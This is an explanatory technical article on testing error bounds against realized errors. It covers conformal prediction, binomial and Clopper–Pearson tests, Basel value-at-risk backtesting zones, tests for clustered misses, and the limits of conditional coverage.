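# Testing error bounds against realized error: coverage, conservatism and ranking quality

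## What does an uncertainty certificate promise?

An uncertainty certificate is a bound on how wrong a prediction may be, together with a probability that the bound holds. Engineers attach such bounds to forecasts, medical predictions and the learned models that control machines, usually because someone will act on the prediction and needs to know how much error to allow for. For example, a grid operator's model might forecast tomorrow's peak demand at 500 megawatts, give or take 20, with 90% probability. If the actual peak is 512 megawatts, the error is 12 and the bound holds, but one day's result is almost no evidence of whether the 90% is accurate.

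Let f(x) be the prediction for an input x, which here is the weather and the day of the week. The realized error e is the absolute difference between the prediction and the true value, measured once the true value is known. The certificate is a number U(x), which may vary with the input, and the claim is that e ≤ U(x) with probability at least 1−α. The nominal level is 1−α. With α = 0.1 it is 90%, so up to one miss in ten is acceptable.

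Coverage is the share of cases in which the realized error stays within the bound. Marginal coverage is this share over all inputs. Conditional coverage is the share for a given input or group of inputs, and it can be much lower than marginal coverage. A bound is valid if its true coverage is at least the nominal level. A valid bound is conservative, or loose, if it is larger than that level requires.

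### Where bounds come from

Some error bounds are proved mathematically. In *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise*, Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues (2026) study a method that estimates an unknown function from noisy samples. The method uses a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two inputs should resemble each other. They assume that the kernel is known and that the function's complexity, measured by a norm that goes with the kernel, is at most a known number B. One part of their bound is B times a quantity that is large where few samples lie nearby, and the other part allows for noise in the samples. The bound doesn't use past prediction errors, so the guarantee depends entirely on the assumptions, and Teutsch and colleagues name a wrong kernel or a wrong B as limitations.

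Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe (2021), in *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression*, report that when proven bounds are too large to use, control engineers commonly replace the constant in the formula with a smaller one chosen ad hoc. The resulting bound has the same form as the proven one, but the proof no longer applies to it.

Calibration on past errors needs much weaker assumptions, but it requires data. The developer sets aside cases with known truth, measures the model's errors on them, and makes the bound large enough to have covered the desired share of those errors. Split conformal prediction, explained below, is the standard way to do this.

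A model may also output a bound directly. A forecasting network may output its own standard deviation, and a language model may write that it is 90% sure (a later section looks at how accurate such statements are). *Dual-Frontier* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which studies agents that plan with a learned model of their environment, does not count a confidence, disagreement or entropy score as an error certificate until some argument establishes that it bounds the error for the cases at hand. That seems right, but a score without such an argument may still track the errors closely, and calibration can turn it into a valid bound.

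### Split conformal prediction

The method dates from 2002. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give its simplest form in four steps:

1. Split the cases with known truth into two parts, and train the predictor f on one part only.
2. Run f on the other part, the calibration set, and record its n errors.
3. Sort these errors from small to large and take the kth smallest, where k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉. The brackets mean rounding up.
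4. Use that error as the bound U(x) for every new case.

With 99 calibration cases and a nominal level of 90%, k is 90, so the bound is the 90th smallest of the 99 errors. If k is larger than n, no error on the list is large enough and the bound must be infinite. At 90%, this happens with eight calibration cases or fewer. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) states that, in general, the bound is infinite whenever α is below 1/(n+1).

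The n+1 appears because the proof ranks the new case's error together with the n calibration errors. If the new case is like the calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n+1 (ties can be broken at random). It exceeds the kth smallest calibration error only if its rank is above k. The chance of that is (n+1−k)/(n+1), which the choice of k keeps at or below α. With 99 calibration cases and k = 90, the chance is 10 in 100.

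This proof does not require the predictor to be accurate. A poor predictor makes large errors on the calibration set and so gets a large bound. By the same counting argument, marginal coverage is at most 1/(n+1) above the nominal level if no two errors tie.

The phrase "like the old ones" refers to an assumption called exchangeability. The n+1 cases are exchangeable if their joint distribution does not depend on their order. This holds for independent draws from one source and for draws without replacement from a finite pool, but not when the new case comes from a changed population. The radiotherapy planning guarantee in *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) therefore depends on the next case being exchangeable with the calibration cases. For a planning agent, the population is easier to change by accident. Zhu and colleagues count the agent's world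 model and its way of choosing candidate actions as part of each case, so altering either one means that new cases come from a different population than the calibration cases.

The four steps give every new case the same bound. To let it vary, the developer first trains an estimate u(x) of how large the error will be, without using the calibration set. The calibration step then sorts the differences e − u(x) instead of the raw errors, and the bound becomes u(x) plus the kth smallest difference, or zero if that sum is negative. Another version divides each error by an estimated spread before sorting, then multiplies the kth smallest ratio by the new case's estimated spread. The rank argument holds for any u, so marginal coverage would be correct even if u were random numbers. Correct coverage after calibration is therefore no evidence that larger bounds go with larger errors.

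### What the probability ranges over

A stated 90% is incomplete until one knows what it is 90% of.

Split conformal prediction guarantees 90% coverage as an average over both new cases and the calibration sets that the developer might have drawn. In *Conformal Prediction Sets Quantify Information Gain* (2026), Zhang and Bates specify that the probability is "taken jointly over the calibration data and the test point". Coverage for the one calibration set actually drawn may be higher or lower, so the guarantee is slightly weaker than the natural reading, which is that 90% of errors on new inputs will stay within the fixed bound.

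Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the coverage from one calibration set follows a Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), provided the cases are independent and without ties and (n+1)(1−α) is a whole number. With 99 calibration cases and a 90% target, that distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. About 46% of calibration sets give a bound whose true coverage is under 90%. Each of those bounds is invalid taken by itself, even though the procedure that produced them meets its guarantee exactly. With 999 calibration cases, the standard deviation shrinks to about 1 point.

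A guarantee over repeated training sets separates the two sources of chance. *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets* (Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2021) builds on tolerance regions, which statisticians developed in the 1940s. Such a region might contain at least 90% of future cases with probability 99% over the training data. The 90% is the coverage, and the 99% is the confidence that a region built from the data in hand achieves it. Split conformal prediction can give this kind of guarantee if the developer picks a larger k. With 99 calibration cases, taking the 94th smallest error instead of the 90th cuts the chance of coverage below 90% from about 46% to about 6%. The bound becomes somewhat larger, and the cases must be independent draws from one distribution, which is a stronger assumption than exchangeability.

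Proven bounds often come with a stronger guarantee that covers all inputs and times at once. Teutsch and colleagues state both a weak and a strong version, with δ in place of α. The weak version guarantees that, for each input and time separately, the error stays within the bound with probability at least 1−δ. The strong version requires that, with probability at least 1−δ, the error stays within the bound at every input and time simultaneously, so a single violation anywhere counts as a failure. In both, the probability is over the noise in the training data, while the unknown function is fixed and the inputs are not drawn at random.

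For 1,000 inputs at a 90% level, the weak version allows 100 misses on average. The strong version requires nine in ten training runs to have no misses on any input.

The strong version, which holds at every input, requires a wider bound. For well-behaved (sub-Gaussian) noise and a single point in time, the noise term in the bound by Teutsch and colleagues has a multiplier of √(2 ln(4Z/δ)), where Z is the number of grid points needed to cover the input space. At δ = 0.1, going from one grid point to a thousand raises the multiplier from 2.7 to 4.6. The extra width can be worthwhile when a controller uses the bound to choose its next input, because the guarantee still holds at the chosen input.

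*Rolling Conformal Prediction in Sequential Model Training* (2026) gives a mixed guarantee, which holds at all time points simultaneously but only on average over inputs. Its level is roughly 1−2α instead of 1−α.

Each of these guarantees needs its own test. For a fixed bound and new inputs, the tester only needs to collect fresh cases and count the misses (the next section covers how many cases). A claim about repeated training sets requires redrawing the training or calibration data many times and recording the coverage each time. A claim about all inputs at once also requires searching the whole input range on every redraw.

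Fiedler and colleagues ran a test of this last type. They generated 50 functions, drew 10,000 training sets of 50 noisy samples for each function, and checked the bound at 1,000 grid points for each training set. With the right kernel, the bound contained the function in every run, even at δ = 0.1, where 1,000 failures in 10,000 would have been acceptable. On these functions, the bound was therefore valid and looser than its stated level required. When they used a kernel that assumes smoother functions than the real ones, the bound failed more often than δ allows for 2 of the 50 functions at δ = 0.1 and for 13 at δ = 0.0001.

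Fiedler and colleagues report that when they repeated the wrong-kernel experiment with functions generated in the more usual way, none of the functions broke the bound too often. A simulation that finds no excess violations may therefore only mean that the tester didn't try the functions that would cause them.

Bounds also differ in what they cover. These kernel bounds limit the distance to the underlying function, whereas a split conformal bound normally covers the next observation, including its noise. A tester who checked a kernel bound against noisy observations would count misses that don't violate the guarantee.

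### Three bounds on ten cases

A user might want more from a bound than coverage. Suppose a predictor makes errors of 1, 2, ..., 10 on ten cases, and three methods supply bounds at a nominal level of 90%. Suppose also that the ten cases are the entire population, so counting gives the true coverage rather than an estimate.

| Realized error | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Covered | Ranking |
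|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bound A | 5 | 9 | 11 | 18 | 19 | 26 | 27 | 33 | 35 | 41 | 10 of 10 | perfect |
| Bound B | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9 of 10 | none |
| Bound C | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 5 | 0 of 10 | perfect |

A and B are valid. C is invalid, and badly so, since every error is twice its bound.

A valid bound is tight if little of it is unnecessary. At the nominal level, nine of the ten cases must be covered. A covers all ten, but its bounds average 22.4 while the errors average 5.5, so it is very loose. B covers exactly nine, and any constant bound below 9 would miss another case, so B is close to as tight as a constant can be. A's bound is still smaller than B's on the two easiest cases, so tightness has to be judged over the whole set of bounds, relative to the coverage they need to reach, rather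 than from a single case.

Ranking quality is how well the order of the bounds, from small to large, matches the order of the errors. A and C both put the ten cases in perfect order, while B doesn't order them. Someone who has time to double-check only the two riskiest cases could use A or C, but not B. An engineer who has to leave physical clearance for the error would choose B, could accept A with some wasted space, and should not use C. But doubling every bound in C would make it cover all ten cases without changing the order. The smallest multiplier that brings a set of bounds to nominal coverage is its required scale factor, which a later section uses to tell loose bounds from invalid ones.

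The table is artificially tidy, because real errors are partly random. Two cases with the same input can have different errors, but a bound that depends only on the input is the same for both. Even a bound based on perfect knowledge of the typical error will sometimes rank cases in the wrong order. For example, if the errors for two inputs follow bell curves centred on zero, one twice as wide as the other, the ideal bound is larger for the input with the wider curve, but that input has the smaller error in about 30% of draws.

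## How many trials show that a bound holds at its stated rate?

To test a fixed bound, the tester collects fresh cases, waits for the true values, and marks each case as a hit or a miss. The test uses only the number of cases n and the number of misses x, not how far each error is from its bound.

If the cases are independent and each has the same probability p of a miss, x follows the binomial distribution:

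P(x misses) = C(n, x) · pˣ · (1−p)ⁿ⁻ˣ

C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose which x of the n cases are misses. The binomial test sets p equal to α, the highest miss rate that a valid bound with nominal level 1−α can have, and adds up the probabilities of x or more misses. If the sum is very small, a valid bound would rarely miss this many cases.

If a 95% bound misses exactly 5% of the time, we expect five misses in 100 fresh cases, and the probability of nine or more is 6.3%. Nine misses are therefore not quite enough to call the bound invalid by the usual 5% convention, but ten are, with a probability of 2.8%. A common shortcut approximates the number of misses with a normal distribution that has the same mean and standard deviation. It gives 3.3% for nine or more misses, which would reverse the conclusion. The exact probability is quick to compute, so there is little reason to use the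 shortcut when only a few misses are expected.

The 6.3% is the probability of seeing a result like this from a bound that is only just valid, not the probability that the bound is valid. That second probability also depends on how much one trusted the bound beforehand.

### The range of miss rates that the data allow

The binomial test checks one miss rate at a time. The Clopper–Pearson interval (1934) gives the full range of miss rates that the data do not rule out. If x misses are observed, the lower end of the interval is the miss rate at which x or more misses would have a probability of 2.5%, and the upper end is the rate at which x or fewer would have that probability. In repeated tests, at least 95% of these intervals contain the true miss rate.

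For 9 misses in 100 cases, the interval runs from 4.2% to 16.4%. The bound's true coverage could therefore be 95.8%, slightly better than its nominal level, or as low as 83.6%. "Not rejected at the 5% level" would be a correct summary of this test, but it would hide most of that range. (A later section uses Clopper–Pearson limits to set the threshold at which a system abstains.)

A bound with miss rate p has no misses in n cases with probability (1−p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate when no misses are observed, 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n. After 300 cases without a miss, the limit is just under 1%, which is barely enough to support a 99% bound and far from enough for a 99.9% bound. A bound that misses 0.5% of cases, five times what the 99.9% level allows, would still have no misses in 300 cases 22% of the time.

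The table shows how the required number of trials grows with the nominal level. The middle column gives the smallest number of trials, all without a miss, that puts the one-sided 95% upper limit on the miss rate at or below the allowed rate. The right-hand column gives the number needed to detect a bound that misses twice as often as it should, with a 5% chance of wrongly rejecting a bound exactly at its nominal level and a 90% chance of catching the bad one.

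| Nominal level | Cases without a miss needed to support it | Cases needed to catch a doubled miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | about 110 |
| 95% | 59 | about 230 |
| 99% | 299 | about 1,200 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | about 12,000 |

Each extra nine in the stated rate, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the number of cases needed by about ten. Supporting a 99.9% bound takes 2,995 cases if there are no misses and about 4,740 if there is one.

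Refuting a 99.9% bound takes far fewer trials than supporting it. Two misses in 300 trials would be enough to refute it, because a valid bound would produce two or more only 3.7% of the time. But a few hundred trials are too few to show that a bound does hold at 99.9%.

Tests will often fail to confirm even a bound that holds at its stated rate. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.1%, the chance of seeing no misses in 2,995 cases is only 5%. That chance rises to 74% if the true miss rate is 0.01%, a tenth of what the level allows. A developer who needs to demonstrate a 99.9% level on a limited budget therefore has a reason to make the bound conservative.

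### How bank regulators chose a cut-off

Bank regulation has the best-documented test of this kind. A bank that calculates its own capital requirement uses a model to state, each day, a loss that it should exceed with only 1% probability. This number is the bank's value-at-risk. It is a 99% bound, with the day's trading loss in the role of the realized error. (Whether such bounds rise and fall with the actual risk is a matter for a later section.)

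The test dates from *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) by the Basel Committee, which sets international standards for bank supervision. Supervisors count a model's misses over the most recent 250 trading days, about one year, and place the model in one of three zones: green for zero to four misses, amber (called yellow in 1996) for five to nine, and red for ten or more.

The current rules, in the Basel Committee's *Internal models approach*, also specify what counts as a miss. The bank compares its bound with the actual loss and with the loss it would have made if the previous evening's positions had stayed unchanged. It counts the misses for each loss separately, and the larger count decides the zone. A day on which the bound or the loss is unavailable counts as a miss. This last rule would be worth copying elsewhere, since a system could otherwise improve its record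 by failing to produce bounds on hard cases.

The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* contains binomial probabilities for models with several levels of true coverage. They give the following chances of landing in each zone:

| True coverage | Green (0–4 misses) | Amber (5–9) | Red (10 or more) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
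| 97% | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 96% | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 95% | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

A sound model falls outside the green zone 10.8% of the time, and a model that misses twice as often as it should stays inside it 43.9% of the time. The 10.8% is the chance that a sound model has five or more misses, because the amber zone begins at five. Amber is defined to begin at the first count for which a sound model has at least a 95% chance of that many misses or fewer. For five misses this chance is 95.88%. The remaining 4% or so understates the false alarm rate because it covers only samples with six or more misses, and samples with exactly five are also amber.

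The 10.8% false alarm rate applies to a single count of misses. The rule takes the larger of two counts, one based on actual losses and one on hypothetical losses. The larger count reaches five at least as often as either one alone, so the rule can raise the false alarm rate but not lower it. Repeating the test also makes a false alarm more likely. Over four separate years, a sound model has a 37% chance of reaching the amber zone at least once.

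The committee says it uses three zones because no single cut-off would keep both kinds of mistake rare. The red zone is for results that a sound model would produce about once in 4,000 samples. For these results, the supervisor automatically raises the bank's capital requirement or may forbid the model. Under the 1996 framework, the requirement also rises in the amber zone unless the bank shows that its model is fundamentally sound, for example by supplying separate results for parts of its portfolio or an explanation for each miss.

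In the current rules, the penalty depends on the number of misses: the capital multiplier is 1.50 in the green zone, 1.70 at five misses and 2.00 in the red zone. Five misses in 250 correspond to 98% coverage. If losses follow a bell curve, a 99% bound is 1.13 times as large as a 98% bound, and multiplying 1.50 by 1.13 gives 1.70. The committee warns that a larger correction may be needed if extreme losses are more common than under a bell curve.

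An extra year of data would improve the test only modestly. Under the guidance's method for setting boundaries at other sample sizes, amber would begin at nine misses in 500 days. The test would then flag a sound model 6.7% of the time, and a model with 98% coverage would stay green 33% of the time.

The limit is far more lenient for individual trading desks. A desk loses the right to use its model if, in a year, it has more than 12 misses at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level. A desk whose 99% bound is accurate almost never has more than 12 misses, but a desk whose 99% bound covers only 95% of days still stays within that limit 52% of the time.

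### Misses that come together

All these probabilities hold only if a miss today doesn't change the chance of a miss tomorrow. This is often untrue in markets, because large price swings tend to cluster. The 1996 framework acknowledges that a sudden change in the markets can cause many misses within a short period.

The best-known count test ignores the order of the misses. Kupiec (1995), in *Techniques for verifying the accuracy of risk measurement models*, proposed comparing the observed miss rate r = x/n with the allowed rate α through a likelihood ratio:

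LR = 2 · [x · ln(r/α) + (n−x) · ln((1−r)/(1−α))]

LR is zero when r equals α and grows as r moves away from α in either direction, so the test can also flag a bound for having too few misses. In large samples, a bound with a true miss rate of exactly α gives an LR above 3.84 about 5% of the time. For 9 misses in 100 at the 95% level, LR is 2.75, which is below 3.84, so the bound passes here too.

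Campbell (2005), in *A Review of Backtesting and Backtesting Procedures*, reports that with one year of data, Kupiec's test has only a 65% chance of rejecting a 99% bound whose true coverage is 97%. Two years of data raise the chance to roughly 90%. Campbell says the one-year test rejects a bound at eight misses in 255 days, but the formula rejects at seven. The 65% figure is correct for a cut-off of seven; for eight, the chance would be about 50%.

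The 3.84 threshold is also unreliable with so few misses. Campbell points out that the formula requires the logarithm of zero when there are no misses. That term is usually treated as zero, in which case 250 days without a miss give an LR of 5.0 and the test rejects the bound. But a bound with exactly 99% coverage has no misses in 8.1% of such years. The test also rejects it in years with seven or more misses, which brings the total to about 9.5% of years instead of 5%. Exact binomial probabilities avoid this problem.

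Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, argued that the correct overall miss rate is not enough when the spread of the errors changes over time. The test that came out of this work compares the miss rate on days after a miss with the miss rate on days after a hit. Suppose a 99% bound has four misses in 250 days, all in a row. The 249 pairs of consecutive days look like this:

| | Next day a hit | Next day a miss |
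|---|---|---|
| After a hit | 244 | 1 |
| After a miss | 1 | 3 |

When four misses in 250 come in a row, the miss rate is 0.4% after a hit and 75% after a miss. The likelihood ratio for separate miss rates against a single one is 23.5, again with a threshold of 3.84, so the run fails the independence test. Yet Kupiec's ratio is only 0.77, and the Basel zone is green. Eight misses spread evenly over the year pass the independence test, with a ratio of 0.5, but land in the amber zone. Campbell uses a similar pair of cases to argue that the run may be the worse sign, since a bank may find it harder to recover from a streak of large losses than from more losses spread over time.

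Adding the two ratios gives a joint test of coverage and independence, but it can detect a faulty bound less often than the independence test alone. In one of Campbell's examples, a 95% bound has the right overall miss rate, but the miss rate is 20% after a miss and 4.2% otherwise. With a year of daily data, the independence test detects this fault 56% of the time and the joint test 50%, because the joint test also checks the overall miss rate, which is correct here.

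Lopez (1998), in *Methods for Evaluating Value-at-Risk Estimates*, measured how well the tests work when volatility changes from day to day. Lopez simulated 1,000 samples and set the test thresholds so that a correct bound would fail 5% of the time. A bound that assumed constant volatility failed the count test in 52% of the samples and the joint test in 56%. For a bound taken from the previous 500 returns, the rates were 23% and 33%. The joint test caught more wrong bounds because it also checks for clusters, but it still missed the second bound in most samples.

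Christoffersen's test also compares only neighbouring days, so it would not detect a pattern in which one miss raised the chance of another a week later, as Campbell notes. A later test by Christoffersen and Pelletier uses the time between misses instead. In one comparison that Campbell cites, this later test detected a faulty bound 46% of the time, against 28% for the test on neighbouring days.

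Clustering also makes the number of misses less informative about the overall miss rate. In Campbell's 20% and 4.2% example, the variance of that number is about 1.4 times what the binomial formula gives, so 250 such days give about as much evidence as 180 independent ones. The same problem arises outside finance whenever cases come in groups, such as many scans of one patient or many steps of one robot run. The safest remedy is to count groups instead of cases, although this can shrink the sample drastically.

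### Coverage that depends on the calibration set

The true coverage of a split conformal bound depends on which calibration set the developer drew, and the previous section gave the distribution of that coverage for some round numbers. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) states the general result that if the bound is the kth smallest of n independent calibration errors without ties, its coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n+1−k.

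Each calibration error is at least as large as some share of all errors in the population, and that share is a uniform random number between 0 and 1, whatever the distribution of the errors. The bound's coverage is the share for the kth smallest of the n calibration errors, so it is the kth smallest of n uniform random numbers. It is at or below a level t exactly when at least k of the n numbers are, which has a binomial probability. Vovk used this connection in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (2012) to work out how large a calibration set needs to be.

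With n = 1,000 calibration cases and α = 0.1, k is 901, and the coverage follows a Beta distribution with parameters 901 and 100. Its mean is 90.01% and its standard deviation is 0.95 percentage points. About 95% of calibration sets give coverage between 88.1% and 91.8%, and about 48% give coverage below 90%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* suggests that about 1,000 calibration cases are enough for most purposes.

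Small calibration sets are much riskier. Ramos and colleagues work through a case with 30 calibration errors and a nominal level of 90%, where coverage has about a 15% chance of being below 85% and about a 4% chance of being below 80%. A developer can also choose a confidence level first and then calculate the calibration set size it requires. *Probably Approximately Correct Guarantees for Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026), which concerns methods for computing where a moving system can end up, does this with the inverse of the Beta distribution. For example, at a nominal level of 90%, a developer needs about 650 calibration cases to be 95% confident that the true coverage is at least 88%.

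The same test result can support different conclusions about a bound and about the code that calibrated it. Suppose a developer calibrates a 90% bound on 1,000 cases, tests it on 1,000 fresh ones and finds 120 misses. The ordinary binomial test checks whether this particular bound is valid. If its true coverage were 90%, 120 or more misses would occur about 2% of the time, so the bound is probably invalid. A test for a mistake in the calibration code must also account for the random choice of calibration cases, which raises the standard deviation of the observed coverage from 0.95 to 1.34 percentage points. Correct code would produce 120 or more misses over 7% of the time, so the code may be fine. The developer should still enlarge the bound or recalibrate it on more data.

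Checking the code requires many calibration sets. *A Gentle Introduction* recommends at least 100 rounds of drawing new calibration and test cases, calibrating again and recording the coverage. The average coverage should be close to the nominal level. With real data there is usually only one pool of cases, so each round splits the same pool at random. This takes little compute, because the errors need computing only once. But the rounds share their cases, so further rounds eventually add almost no information about the population.

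The histogram from such a check should be wider than the Beta distribution, because the Beta distribution describes coverage on an unlimited test set. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) plots simulated coverage against the Beta distribution's 5% and 95% quantiles for several test set sizes. If the test set is as large as the calibration set, only about 76% of the results should fall between those quantiles, instead of 90%, so a shortfall of that size doesn't indicate a bug.

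Ramos and colleagues show that dependence between the calibration errors, as in a time series, changes the distribution of the coverage. They also show that a difference between calibration and test cases shifts the coverage that a given bound achieves.

### When a whole training run is one trial

Some certificates bound a model's average risk, which is its mean loss over the whole population. For a diagnostic model, this could be the long-run share of wrong diagnoses. One training run produces one model with one true average risk and one bound, so it gives a single hit or miss. Evaluating the model on 10,000 more patients would measure its average risk more precisely but wouldn't add another trial of the bound. By the table above, supporting a 95% level takes at least 59 training runs, each on fresh data and all of them hits.

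*When Is Accuracy Evidence?* (Gorriz, 2026) studies such bounds for the small samples common in brain imaging. One of the simplest is Hoeffding's bound. For a loss between 0 and 1, it is the average loss on n independent cases plus √(ln(1/δ)/(2n)), where δ is the allowed chance of failure. With 100 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound is 12.2 percentage points above the average loss.

With 100 test cases, Hoeffding's 95% upper bound on a model's error rate is at least 12.2%, even if no errors are observed. If the true error rate is 10%, the bound is therefore always above it, and its coverage is 100% instead of the nominal 95%. With ten observed errors, Hoeffding's bound is 22.2%, while the one-sided Clopper–Pearson limit, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is 16.4%.

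Ten-fold cross-validation can provide much less evidence than ten independent trials. It splits the data into ten parts (folds), trains ten models, each on nine of the parts, and tests each model on the remaining part. Any two of the training sets share eight-ninths of their cases, and Gorriz warns that adding folds does not necessarily add evidence when the results depend strongly on each other. If every pair of results had a correlation of 0.5, the average of all ten would be about as precise as the average of 1.8 independent results.

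The practical alternative is to simulate data from a population the tester has defined. Gorriz did this with two classes of cases, each a mixture of normal distributions that included small subgroups. Each trial draws a small sample, trains a linear classifier, computes the bound and compares it with the classifier's true risk, which the tester can calculate because the population is known. Repeating the trial many times gives the bound's coverage and its average distance above the true risk.

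When samples were small relative to the number of subgroups and measurements, cross-validation could make the bounds worse because some folds contained too few members of a small subgroup. Training and testing on the full sample, with a correction for the resulting optimism, could give bounds that were still valid and closer to the true risk. This advantage disappeared in larger samples.

Simulated trials take little compute, so a tester can usually run enough of them. If the true coverage is 95%, 10,000 trials estimate it with a standard error of 0.2 percentage points. Choosing the population is harder. A tester should include populations designed to break the bound as well as ones that resemble the expected data, as the wrong-kernel experiment by Fiedler and colleagues showed.

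## Why can a bound hold on average and fail for some inputs?

The tests in the previous section pool all inputs, so a bound can pass them while failing badly for one group of inputs. Suppose 80% of a model's inputs are easy, 20% are hard, and a 90% bound covers 99% of the easy ones. It then has to cover only 54% of the hard ones, because 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 54% = 90%. If only 10% of the inputs are hard, the bound can reach 90% overall while covering just 9% of them.

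An ordinary population can produce this gap. If every case gets the same bound, as in the simplest split conformal prediction, and the errors follow bell curves, then 99% coverage on easy cases and 54% on hard ones means the hard errors are about 3.5 times as spread out as the easy ones.

*The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts a range for how far a drug will lower each patient's blood pressure. The ranges could be right for 95% of patients overall but for none of the patients under 25. Similarly, a bound on the harm from an agent's actions could reach its nominal level by holding mainly on harmless actions.

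In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk measured such differences on a spam filter. The certificate is a set of labels, and a miss is a set that leaves out the correct label. Vovk calibrated the sets on 999 messages for a 5% miss rate and tested them on 1,000 others, using eight random splits. The average miss rate was 5.75%, but it was 6.70% for messages with few dollar signs and 2.86% for the rest.

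The gap between the true classes was wider, at 3.64% for legitimate email and 9.06% for spam. When Vovk calibrated each class separately, the miss rates were 5.10% and 5.15%. (Coverage for a given class is a different property from coverage for a given input, since the filter doesn't know the class in advance.)

Bounds that a model produces directly can vary in the same way. Das, Ostertag-Henning and colleagues (2026), in *NAE, Statistically*, trained a network to estimate a probability density that they knew exactly. On test data, the network's intervals covered the true value slightly less often than their nominal level. The shortfall was mostly larger in regions with little training data, although coverage was also worse in the densest region than in an intermediate one.

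### Why no method can rule this out

Ideally, a bound would hold with probability at least 1−α for every input, whatever the distribution of the data:

P(e ≤ U(x) | x) ≥ 1−α for almost every x

Vovk proved that no useful method can guarantee coverage of at least 1−α at every input for every data distribution, building on a lemma by Lei and Wasserman in *Distribution Free Prediction Bands* (2012). A method with this guarantee must give an infinite bound with probability at least 1−α at almost every input, except those that have a positive probability of recurring exactly.

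The proof uses a hypothetical change to the population that would not show up in the data. Suppose a method uses 1,000 cases and often gives finite bounds in some region of the input space. If a smaller region within it contains only 1 in 100,000 inputs, there is a 99% chance that none of the 1,000 cases fall there.

A second population could be identical to the first except that errors in the small region are far larger than the method's finite bounds. Samples from the two populations look the same 99% of the time, so the method gives the same finite bounds in both, and in the second population those bounds almost always fail. A guarantee for every distribution must hold for the second population too, so the method can't give finite bounds in the small region much more often than α of the time, and any excess over α goes to zero as the region shrinks.

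A method can reach this limit without learning anything from the data. *Two fundamental limits for uncertainty quantification in predictive inference* (Areces, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) describes one that allows every possible value with probability 1−α and otherwise allows none. This method is useless, even though it has exactly the right coverage for every input.

The result depends heavily on the phrase "whatever the distribution". If errors change smoothly with the input, nearby cases are informative, and some methods have conditional coverage that approaches the nominal level as the data grow. But the developer has to assume this smoothness, and a finite sample can't fully confirm it.

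A natural compromise is to require coverage only in reasonably large groups. Barber and colleagues consider a guarantee of at least 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population. A crude way to get this guarantee is to use a bound with 99.5% marginal coverage. If the bound failed for more than 5% of cases in any group that large, those failures alone would push the overall miss rate above 0.5%.

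One way to guarantee 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of inputs is to use a 99.5% bound for all inputs. "The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference" proves that, for continuous inputs, no method with this guarantee can give essentially smaller bounds on average. For errors that follow a bell curve, a 99.5% bound is 1.43 times as large as a 95% bound, and it needs at least 199 calibration cases to be finite, instead of 19. The guarantee requires such large bounds because "every group" includes arbitrary collections of inputs with nothing in common, which no doctor or patient would care about.

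The task becomes feasible if the developer names the groups in advance. If the groups don't overlap, calibrating each one on its own cases is enough. Vovk suggests that a typical group have at least about 100 cases. For overlapping groups, Barber and colleagues compute a bound for every sufficiently large group that contains the new input and use the largest bound.

*PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* describes a more general condition.

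This 2026 paper states the condition using a weight function w(x). The average of w(x) · (Z − (1−α)) must be zero, where Z is 1 for a hit and 0 for a miss. If w is 1 inside a group and 0 outside it, the condition requires exact coverage for that group. Other choices of w allow partial membership.

A more varied family of groups needs more calibration data. The VC dimension, a standard measure of this variety, is the largest number of inputs that the family can divide in every possible way. For example, the family of all balls in a space of ten measurements has dimension 11. Areces and colleagues prove that with n calibration cases and a family of dimension d, no method can guarantee a coverage error below a constant times √(dα(1−α)/n). Halving this limit therefore takes four times as many cases.

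### Groups, slabs and sizes

Since no method can guarantee conditional coverage, a tester has to measure how far a given bound is from it. The simplest approach is to divide the test cases into groups and compute the coverage C_g in each group g. The coverage gap is the average distance from the nominal level over the G groups:

CovGap = (1/G) · Σ |C_g − (1−α)|

A weighted version counts each group in proportion to its size.

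Easy and hard cases in the same group can cancel out, which makes the gap too small. Random variation inflates the gap, so with 100 cases per group, even a 90% bound with perfect conditional coverage would have an average gap of about 2.4 percentage points.

Worst-slab coverage doesn't need groups chosen in advance. A slab is the set of inputs between two parallel planes, a ≤ v·x ≤ b, where v is a direction in the input space. The tester tries many directions and positions, and reports the lowest coverage in any slab that holds at least a share δ of the cases:

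WSC = min over v, a, b of the coverage in the slab

The lowest coverage found by searching over slabs is biased downward. Even if every slab has a true coverage of 90%, some will have lower coverage in the sample by chance, and the search selects the lowest. The bias grows with the number of input dimensions because there are more slabs to search. One remedy is to choose the slab using half of the test cases and measure its coverage on the other half.

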